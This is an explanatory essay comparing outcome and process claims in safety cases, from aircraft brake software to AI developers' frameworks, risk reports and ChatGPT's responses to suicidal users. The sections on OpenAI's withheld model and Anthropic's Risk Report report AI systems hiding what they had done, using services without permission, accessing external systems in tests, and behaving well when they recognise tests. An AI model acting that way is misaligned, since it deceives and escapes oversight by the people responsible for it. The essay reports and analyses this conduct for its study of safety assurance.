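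Process evidence can also support the outcome claim itself, so it shouldn't be limited to this supporting role. Calculations based on "possible perfection" use it to estimate the chance that a program has no faults, which tests can't establish when failures are very rare. This estimate is much harder to justify than a claim that the testers used the right version, so the safety case should identify it as an estimate and explain where it came from.

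### Two demands on nuclear software

Britain's nuclear regulator expects two kinds of support for software on which a plant's safety significantly depends. *Production excellence* covers the developer's work, including its standards, quality management and testing. *Independent confidence-building* means that people independent of the supplier examine the finished software and its tests. The plant's operator has to compensate for any weaknesses in the developer's work, for instance with further analysis. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* notes that the regulator's principles set high-level goals and let operators decide how to meet them, but also call for compliance with appropriate standards throughout development.

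Independent examination is valuable partly because certificates usually come with a summary of the assessment but few details of the tests. Guerra and Hinde report finding significant weaknesses in the development of a system that already had a SIL 3 certificate. The risk they describe is real, although their employer sells such assessments and so has an interest in the conclusion.

They recommend combining three lines of work: showing that the device behaves as claimed, looking for its vulnerabilities, and checking compliance with standards. Each can guide the others. For example, if an audit finds that reviewers never looked at the code for handling sensor failures, the assessors know to test that code hardest. Combining them also helps with an old device whose development records have been lost, because extra tests can partly make up for the missing evidence.

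Independence has limits, however. A second team that took the S18's requirements as given would miss the problem on a wet runway too.

*Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid, 2013) uses the software for an aircraft's wheel brakes to compare writing a safety argument with following prescriptive guidelines. It concludes that the two approaches complement each other, and that engineers following DO-178C still need an argument to explain how the evidence supports safety. All four authors had already advocated safety arguments, and a worked example can't show which approach prevents more accidents.

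### Rebuilding the argument for the S18's brakes

The argument "The braking software is safe because we developed it to Level A" draws a conclusion about outcomes from a single premise about process. A better version starts from the outcome and works down to the evidence.

The S18 may lose all its braking in no more than five landings in ten million. In the earlier example, in which the pressure tank works nine times in ten, hydraulic failures account for one of those five. If nothing else can disable the brakes, the software's share is four. The top-level claim about the software is therefore:

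> The controller's software causes a complete loss of braking in fewer than four landings in ten million.

Suppose the engineers have made two changes to the design. The controller may now release no more than four brakes at once, even if all eight wheels have stopped turning. A separate timer checks that the controller is running. If the controller stops, the timer shuts off the first hydraulic circuit, which makes the valve switch to the second.

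The table gives the claims below the top-level claim, with the evidence for each.

| Claim | Product evidence | Process evidence that backs it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three behaviours below are enough to prevent the software from causing a complete loss of braking | An analysis of what happens if each output is missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong; trials on wet runways | The analysts were independent of the designers and included brake and runway specialists | Nobody may have thought of some condition |
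| The controller never releases more than four brakes at once | A mathematical proof covering all inputs; simulated landings with all eight wheels stopped | Someone competent checked that the proof describes the real program | The compiler or computer may not behave as the proof assumes |
| The right pressure reaches the brakes within 0.2 seconds of the pilot pressing the pedals | An analysis of the program's longest response time; measurements on the aircraft's own computer | Independent testers used calibrated instruments | The analysis may have missed a slow path through the program |
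| If the controller stops running, the second circuit takes over within a second | Tests in which engineers deliberately stop the controller during simulated landings | Records show that the timer in the tests was the production model | Real faults may differ from the ones that engineers introduced |

Every test and proof in the table relies on one item of process evidence, a record that the engineers examined the same version of the software the airline will receive.

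Most of the work for Level A is still useful as backing evidence, including the independent reviews, configuration records and MC/DC results. But meeting Level A alone would not produce the wet runway trials or the check that the list of behaviours is complete.

The safety case still has to get from these behaviours to a rate. If the controller stops in fewer than one landing in 10,000, and the timer then fails fewer than one time in 1,000, the two together cause a loss of braking in fewer than

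1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 landing in 10 million,

provided the failures are independent. By the usual rule for testing without a failure, engineers can support the first figure with about 46,000 simulated landings and the second with about 4,600 deliberate stoppages, each at 99% confidence.

That leaves three landings in ten million for a controller that keeps running but does the wrong thing. Supporting this figure by testing alone would take about 15 million landings without a failure, so the manufacturer has to rely on its proof and its timing analysis. The inductive gap is still there, but it is now in a place where a reader can see it. An honest safety case would say so:

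> Tests support our figure for a controller that stops running. We have not measured how often a running controller would fail to brake the aircraft. We believe this will happen in fewer than three landings in ten million, because we have proved that the controller cannot release more than four brakes and have analysed how quickly it responds. We could be wrong if the proof does not match the program, or if our hazard analysis missed a way to lose braking.

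### What happens when a piece is missing

Suppose an auditor finds no record of which version of the software the engineers tested. The test results are still genuine, but nobody knows whether they describe the program on the aircraft, so they can't support claims about any of the three behaviours. The missing record doesn't make the brakes more dangerous, and the engineers might repair the argument quickly by showing that the tested and installed programs are identical. Otherwise, they have to repeat the tests on the installed version.

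Losing a less important process claim does less damage. For example, if the people who measured the response time also wrote the code, a reader should trust their measurements less. The analysis of the longest response time still supports the claim about response time, as long as somebody else did that analysis.

If the records are complete but the results of the deliberate stoppages are missing, the claim that the second circuit takes over loses its only direct evidence. Evidence that the timer was the production model can't replace those results, because it only served to back them. The other two behaviours keep their support, but the top-level claim fails because it needs all three. Weaver and colleagues' rule about two independent items would have exposed this weakness earlier. By contrast, if the simulated landings with eight stopped wheels were missing, the proof would still support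 the limit of four released brakes.

If the software failed a test, the safety case would be weaker than if the test were missing. If the second circuit did not take over in 50 of 4,600 stoppages, the timer's failure rate would be about one in 92, and the claim of one in 1,000 would almost certainly be false. Process evidence could not outweigh this result unless it showed that the test was faulty.

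If an auditor finds that one review never took place, the claim "We developed it to Level A" may be false, but a reader of the original argument can't tell which behaviours of the brakes are now in doubt, if any.

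## What do AI developers' commitments and frameworks claim?

The companies that build the most advanced AI models largely write their own safety rules. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that twelve of them published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary. A frontier safety framework explains how a developer will assess severe risks from its most advanced models and what safeguards it will apply. "We followed our framework" is therefore a process-compliance claim, like "We developed the software to Level A", except that the developer wrote the rules and can change them.

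### Four kinds of statement

Developers make four main kinds of public statement about safety, often in the same document.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says that "we aim to make sure that the benefits of our models exceed their costs". This describes what the company is trying to achieve, so a harmful model would not show it to be false, just as an accident does not refute a design-intent claim. Unlike a design-intent claim, however, the aim cannot be checked against drawings.

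A commitment is about what the company will do, usually under some condition. In the same policy, Anthropic promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, "we will delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.

In a compliance statement, a company reports that it did what its rules or promises required. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage by any later model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026, Anthropic published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6, "consistent with that commitment". Anyone can check that the report exists, but its existence doesn't show that the risk is low.

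A risk statement is an outcome claim about how likely a model is to cause harm. After finding lapses in its own compliance in 2024, Anthropic wrote that the lapses had "posed minimal risk to the safety of our models". It has since claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) was low as of July 2026. The evaluation group METR has reviewed that claim. Developers sometimes admit they can't claim that risk is low. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote about biological risks that "we can no longer make a strong argument that risks are low". It added that its quick tests couldn't show that the risks were high either.

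OpenAI's *AI policy window* says, "We will advocate for compatible international approaches." This is worded like a commitment, but almost any amount of advocacy would satisfy it, so in practice it is an intention.

### Kept promises and harmful models

A commitment describes a company's plans rather than any present fact about a model. For example, Anthropic's commitment to delay development in some future situation doesn't show how its current models behave.

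Harm can also occur when a developer keeps all its commitments. Suppose a company promises to put a filter on any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and does so. If an attacker gets past the filter, the company has still kept its promise.

Conversely, a company can break a promise without making anyone less safe. Anthropic's first framework required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one set three days late. We can infer almost nothing about risk from that delay. In the review that disclosed it, Anthropic also reported a more worrying lapse. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. A test that understates what a model can do might wrongly place it below a danger threshold, though Anthropic thought a substantial understatement was unlikely.

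Anthropic dealt with the late evaluations partly by extending the interval to six months. It reasonably argued that rushing makes evaluations worse. But a manufacturer that misses a DO-178C objective can't become compliant again by rewriting the objective.

### From a threshold to a release

Most frontier safety frameworks are based on "if-then" rules. The developer names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and evaluates whether each new model reaches that threshold. If a model does, the developer has to add safeguards before deciding whether to release it.

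OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends the safeguards.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the company's model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity.

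Crossing even the highest threshold does not rule out a release. It raises the standard that the safeguards must meet, and that standard is a matter of judgement. For the S18's brakes, "extremely remote" means about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, but OpenAI attaches no such number to "sufficiently minimized". A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the framework sets no level of assurance and therefore "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI could reply that nobody knows how to measure the probability of an AI-enabled catastrophe, so a number would only look precise. That is a fair reason to leave the number out, but it means readers can't tell from "we followed our framework" how much risk remains.

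Anthropic's current policy departs from the usual pattern. It has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. Earlier versions listed required safeguards for a threshold. For future models, Anthropic now recommends that developers "make a strong argument" about risk instead. For example, a developer whose model could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon should argue that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Such an argument is very close to a safety case whose top-level claim is about outcomes.

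However, that is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other developers don't. Its unconditional promises are mostly procedural. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the evidence about its models and explaining whether their benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. About once a year, an outside reviewer will check the company's "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

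Other outside reviewers assess the substance of a Risk Report, including the overall level of risk. Anthropic requires this review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that matters, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it.

Much therefore depends on what "highly capable" means, and the definition has changed. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, the company clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Under the July version, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. If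 the normal rate is a ninefold improvement per year, doubling it means two years' progress in one:

9 × 9 = 81 times.

Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the revisions look like honest attempts to define it. But the company's promises to delay depend on this definition, so whoever settles it also decides when those promises apply.

### Grading the documents

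The most detailed comparison of these frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), scored twelve of them for the organisation SaferAI. It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the developer states the maximum risk it will accept.

Each criterion gets a score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%. "We may consider" earns less than "we will". The researchers weighted the criteria by their own view of how much each matters, then gave equal weight to four areas. These are some of the results:

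| Developer | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
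| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that copies the best existing practice on each criterion. It would score three times the median, which suggests that developers could improve their frameworks a good deal without inventing new practices.

The order of the top two companies depends on how the areas are weighted. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because of its governance score. If governance were excluded, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 29%.

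Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, which is the most important weakness for anyone who wants to infer safety from compliance. Stelling and colleagues describe how that inference should work. When a measure of danger reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a matching level, and the developer explains why this keeps the remaining risk below its stated maximum. Without a stated maximum, a developer can apply every safeguard it promised without having said what level of risk it was aiming for.

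The scores apply only to documents, and a developer may do more than it publishes or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The scores also don't measure whether the promised processes are good. A company could score highly for setting clear thresholds even if they were so high that a dangerous model would fall below them.

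There are other reasons to be cautious about these scores. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. SaferAI also put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. The researchers say that better frameworks could substantially improve safety if higher-quality frameworks go with lower risk. That link is an assumption, much like the one that stricter development processes produce safer software.

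### Anthropic's promise to pause

The version that SaferAI graded contained a promise that Anthropic no longer makes. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's first framework, from 2023, which required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was still a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Neither promise depended on what competitors did.

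Version 3.0 removed the promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It gives several reasons:

- If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet.
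- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how dangerous its models' biological knowledge was, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
- A single company may be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. Researchers at RAND described the highest level of security against theft of a model as "currently not possible".
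- Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

Anthropic also says it rejected the option of defining the stricter safeguards so that it could easily comply with them. Dropping the promise openly was better than keeping it on paper and making compliance with it worthless.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The critics can answer that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, as it does when there are competitors.

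Whether Anthropic broke its word is debatable. It had always described the policy as open to revision, and it says it changed the rule before its models reached the levels where the rule would have been hardest to follow. But the promise is no longer evidence of what Anthropic would do under pressure, and the change is some reason to discount similar promises from other companies.

In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two narrower cases. The first is when it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model. The second is when all its competitors at that level can make strong arguments that their own models are safe, in which case Anthropic will match their precautions before continuing. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation that originally worried Anthropic. For cases like that, the company says only that it "would strongly consider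 pausing".

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to hide what it had or hadn't done during tasks and had used outside services without permission.

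The decision is better evidence than any written promise that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release over safety. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's commitments bind it, because Gangwar mentions no published rule that required the decision. OpenAI's framework may have played a part. Although its thresholds concern what a model can do and GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that dangerous cyber capabilities do trigger safeguards against misalignment. Even so, an outsider can't tell exactly where the "bar" was, or whether the next model with the same faults would fail to meet it.

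A model that ignores instructions and conceals its mistakes is also a poor product, so the episode doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a safety rule blocked the release of a model that customers would like. Gangwar adds that the company could still release the model later.

An earlier decision comes closer to testing the framework, because it requires safeguards during the development of the most dangerous models. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. But OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework at the same time, so this case also can't show that OpenAI paused because the existing version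 required it.

### What the law adds

California and the European Union have both given frameworks some legal weight. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish one. It treats the four kinds of statement differently:

| Statement | What would count against it | Treatment under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| "We aim to" | Evidence that the company wasn't trying | No penalty merely for missing the aim |
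| "We will, if" | The condition arose and the company didn't act | A large developer can be fined for not complying with its own framework |
| "We followed our framework" | Records of a missed step | Unlawful for a large developer if materially false or misleading |
| "The risk is low" | Evidence about the model and its safeguards | Unlawful if materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk |

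Fines can reach $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as violating a framework. The law exempts false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A catastrophe would therefore not prove that an earlier assurance of low risk was unlawful, and a court would have to ask what the company knew at the time and whether it had good grounds for the assurance.

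SB 53 does not require the risk of catastrophe to be low. A developer could lawfully announce that its model posed a serious risk of catastrophe and release it anyway, if its framework allowed this. The developer may also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

These rules give developers a reason to write cautiously, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to violate, unlike a promise to pause at a defined threshold.

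Both companies also keep their legal documents separate from the frameworks described above. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what the law requires, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further. Breaking a promise in a voluntary document might therefore not violate the framework that California enforces. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is harder to avoid because it is not limited to any one document.

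The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to demanding an outcome claim. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models could cause large-scale harm must set out in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify that method. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by that method, and they must explain to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. But the developer still proposes the criteria, so the protection depends on how critically the AI Office reads the justification.

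### Why commitments are worth having

For catastrophic risks, nobody can wait for an accident record like Waymo's, but an auditor can check whether a developer is keeping a commitment before any harm occurs. For instance, Anthropic promises to share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and to give staff a way to report breaches anonymously. An outsider with access to the company's records could confirm both within days. Employees who read the full report could also object if the public version was misleading.

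Commitments also make it visible when a developer departs from them. Anthropic could admit to finishing its evaluations three days late only because it had set a deadline. Critics could identify the day it dropped its promise to pause, and compare the old wording with the new, because the company publishes every version with a list of changes. A developer that had never promised to pause would not have attracted this criticism, even if its models were just as dangerous. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker without clear justification, and that without a list of changes outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat from earlier commitments.

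Some evidence suggests that commitments change what companies do. Anthropic credits its framework with pushing it to develop classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It put these and other stricter safeguards into use in May 2025. It also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company might have built the classifiers without a framework. Either way, people outside the company can attack the classifiers and measure how well they work.

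## What would support an outcome claim about an AI model?

A developer can support an outcome claim about an AI model's fairly common failures by looking for them in real conversations. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the developer has to argue from what the model can do, how it behaves in tests and what would stop it.

### From "is trained to" to what happens

Some people tell ChatGPT that they are thinking about suicide. The section "What ChatGPT is designed to do" in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) states that in this situation "ChatGPT is trained to direct people to seek professional help". In the United States, for example, ChatGPT refers them to the 988 crisis line.

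This is a design-intent claim, so one bad conversation would not refute it. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

To learn what happens to suicidal users, a reader has to follow the claim through four stages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, has evidence about three of them:

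| Stage | What OpenAI published | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The written specification of good behaviour | A description of its guides to good and bad responses | Whether the responses it wants are the best ones for users |
| Behaviour in tests | 91% compliance in more than 1,000 hard conversations | How often the model fails ordinary users |
| Behaviour in real conversations | An estimated 65% fall in the rate of non-compliant responses | The rate before and after the fall |
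| Effects on people | No figures | Whether users sought help, and whether they would have done so anyway |

The specification is harder to settle for a model than for brakes because experts disagree about what a good response is. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI by writing ideal responses or rating the model's. When they judged whether a response was desirable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. A claim that a model responds well 99% of the time means little unless readers also know who judged the responses and by what standard.

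### What the hard tests measure

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because they were likely to produce bad responses. An updated version scored 91% and the previous version 77%, so the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%. OpenAI warned that the error rates were "not representative of average production traffic", so the 9% figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT was failing suicidal users.

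A test like this can also exaggerate an improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its benchmarks around cases its existing models handled badly. Suppose two versions of a model each fail in 5% of conversations, independently of each other. On a test made up of the older version's failures, the older version would score 0% and the newer one about 95%, although neither is safer overall.

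OpenAI's estimate from real use suggests that at least some of the improvement was genuine, but that estimate has its own gaps.

### Counting failures in real use

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If the same share applied to them, more than a million people a week would have such conversations.

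The 65% fall is the closest OpenAI comes to an outcome claim, but without the starting rate, nobody outside the company can work out how many people still get a bad response. The number would have dropped from 150 to about 53 if the model had been failing 10% of those 1,500 people, and from 15 to about 5 if it had been failing 1%.

The 0.15% is uncertain because OpenAI has to detect these conversations before it can count them. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the people planning suicide and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 people planning suicide and about 1,000 others. A simple count of flagged users would give 0.23% instead of 0.15%.

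The 150 people the detector missed are a more serious problem. If their distress was too subtle for the detector, the chatbot may have missed it too, and those failures would not appear in the company's figures.

### Effects on people, and the lawsuits

Directing someone to a crisis line helps only if it changes what they do. According to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release*, OpenAI denied responsibility in a wrongful-death suit over an American teenager's death and said ChatGPT had encouraged the teenager to seek help. If so, the model did what OpenAI had trained it to do at least once, and the teenager still died. Neither fact shows what effect ChatGPT had. That depends on the rest of the conversations and on what would have happened without them.

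Researchers could randomly give users one of two responses that clinicians consider safe, then compare how many in each group contact a crisis service. They could not ethically withhold help from a control group, so the study would show which response works better, not whether the chatbot does more good than harm overall. Users would also have to consent to sensitive follow-up.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

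OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. This is a claim about what it has built and how that compares with competitors' products, so it could be true even if the protections fail too often. Even if the states prove their allegations, they will have shown only that these failures happen, not how often, because lawsuits concentrate on conversations that went wrong.

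### What 3,000 good conversations would show

Suppose a developer takes a random sample of 3,000 real conversations in which users show signs of suicidal planning, and clinicians find no failures in any of them. By the usual rule for testing without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

−ln(0.05) / 3,000 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

That limit still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million such conversations. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million conversations without a failure.

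Even 3,000 relevant cases are hard to find. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%, a random sample of 3,000 users would include only four or five who show these signs. If the model responded well to all five, the failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the same level of confidence. To find 3,000 such users, the developer would have to search the conversations of about two million. This is a good reason to also use artificial tests, as OpenAI does.

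The clinicians also have to recognise failures when they see them. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

Whether the limit applies to a single response or a whole conversation also matters. If a chatbot fails in one response in 1,000, independently each time, someone who receives 100 responses has a nearly 10% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, the chance is higher, and tests with short conversations won't show the increase.

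The calculation also assumes that future conversations will resemble the sample. People who try to get around the safeguards break this assumption, because they keep changing their approach until something works. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of working, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then share the method. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's addendum use known techniques, so they can't show how the model would respond to a new one.

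Finally, the result applies only to the version that the clinicians examined. OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025, seven weeks after the previous version. These are some of the scores in the addendum:

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |

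The update improved most scores but slightly lowered the one for extremism. OpenAI released the August version before the test on delusions, psychosis and mania existed, so nobody could have known that version would score 27% on it.

### Newer figures

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further improvements on tests in which the risk becomes clear only gradually. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, "safe-response performance" improved by 50%. When the warning signs were spread over separate conversations, it improved by 39% for GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in May 2026.

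These figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in hard, long conversations. If the rate of safe responses rose by 50% in the newer tests, it must have started at two-thirds or lower, because it can't exceed 100%. The most likely explanation is that the newer tests were harder, not that the models had become worse. Either way, a score of 95% describes a model's performance only on the set of conversations used in the test.

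When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. This claim compares two models without stating how often either fails. To know the risk, a reader needs a failure rate in real use for a named version over a stated period, an explanation of who judged the conversations, and an estimate of how many relevant ones the company missed.

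### Three reasons to expect no catastrophe

A company can't sample past catastrophes to estimate how often its models will cause one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) instead makes a structured argument that the risk from misalignment is low. The company previously rated this risk "very low", according to a commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's argument has eight main claims, most of which give one of three kinds of reason:

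- The models can't do it. Anthropic argues that they probably lack strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
- The models won't try. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that they have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about, given how it trained and tested them.
- Something would stop them. Anthropic argues that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It is less confident of this for pervasive misalignment, where it calls prevention only "somewhat likely".

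Showing that a model can evade monitoring would undermine the first reason, even if the model had never tried to in ordinary use. Evidence of hidden goals would undermine the second, and a monitor that missed planted examples of sabotage would undermine the third.

A simple calculation shows why it matters which reason supports the conclusion. Let *c* be the chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, *m* the chance that it would try if it were capable, and *s* the chance that the safeguards would then fail. The risk is

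*c* × *m* × *s*.

Suppose assessors are confident that *c* is 1% but know nothing about *m* and *s*. The risk is then at most 1%. If *c* rises to 50% in the next model, the limit rises to 50%, even though the training and safeguards are no worse. To bring the limit back to 1%, the developer would have to show that *m* × *s* is no more than 2%.

### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards.

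They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The second criticism is especially damaging because evidence supports a claim only if it would probably look different if the claim were false. Suppose an assessment always gives a result of "low" when the risk is low, but also does so nine times in ten when the risk is high. A reader who began with even odds should be only 53% confident that the risk is low after seeing a "low" result.

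Anthropic had left some examples out of its public report, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine its reasoning better than the facts behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

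METR had much wider access when it assessed a different danger, that AI systems will speed up AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

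METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also cites limited capability as one reason for agreeing that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low. This can be a sound reason, but a developer has to establish it again for each more capable model. Eventually, the case for safety will have to depend on training and safeguards.

### Why training and safeguards are harder to rely on

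Evidence about training depends heavily on tests, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. METR (2026) raised this problem in its March review of an earlier Anthropic report, and Anthropic lists it as a limitation of its August argument.

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it doesn't recognise are informative. If it recognises 90% of 3,000 successful tests, only 300 are informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. The 1% limit also assumes that those 300 tests resemble real use.

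Anthropic has four lines of evidence against hidden, pervasive misalignment, including its experience with earlier models and its direct assessment of the current ones. It claims each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they make it "very unlikely". Combining them this way is reasonable if they don't share a weakness. But if earlier models also recognised tests, Anthropic's experience with them may be misleading for the same reason as its assessment of the current ones.

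Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training made models safer or just taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra also thinks it is too early to focus on "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute.

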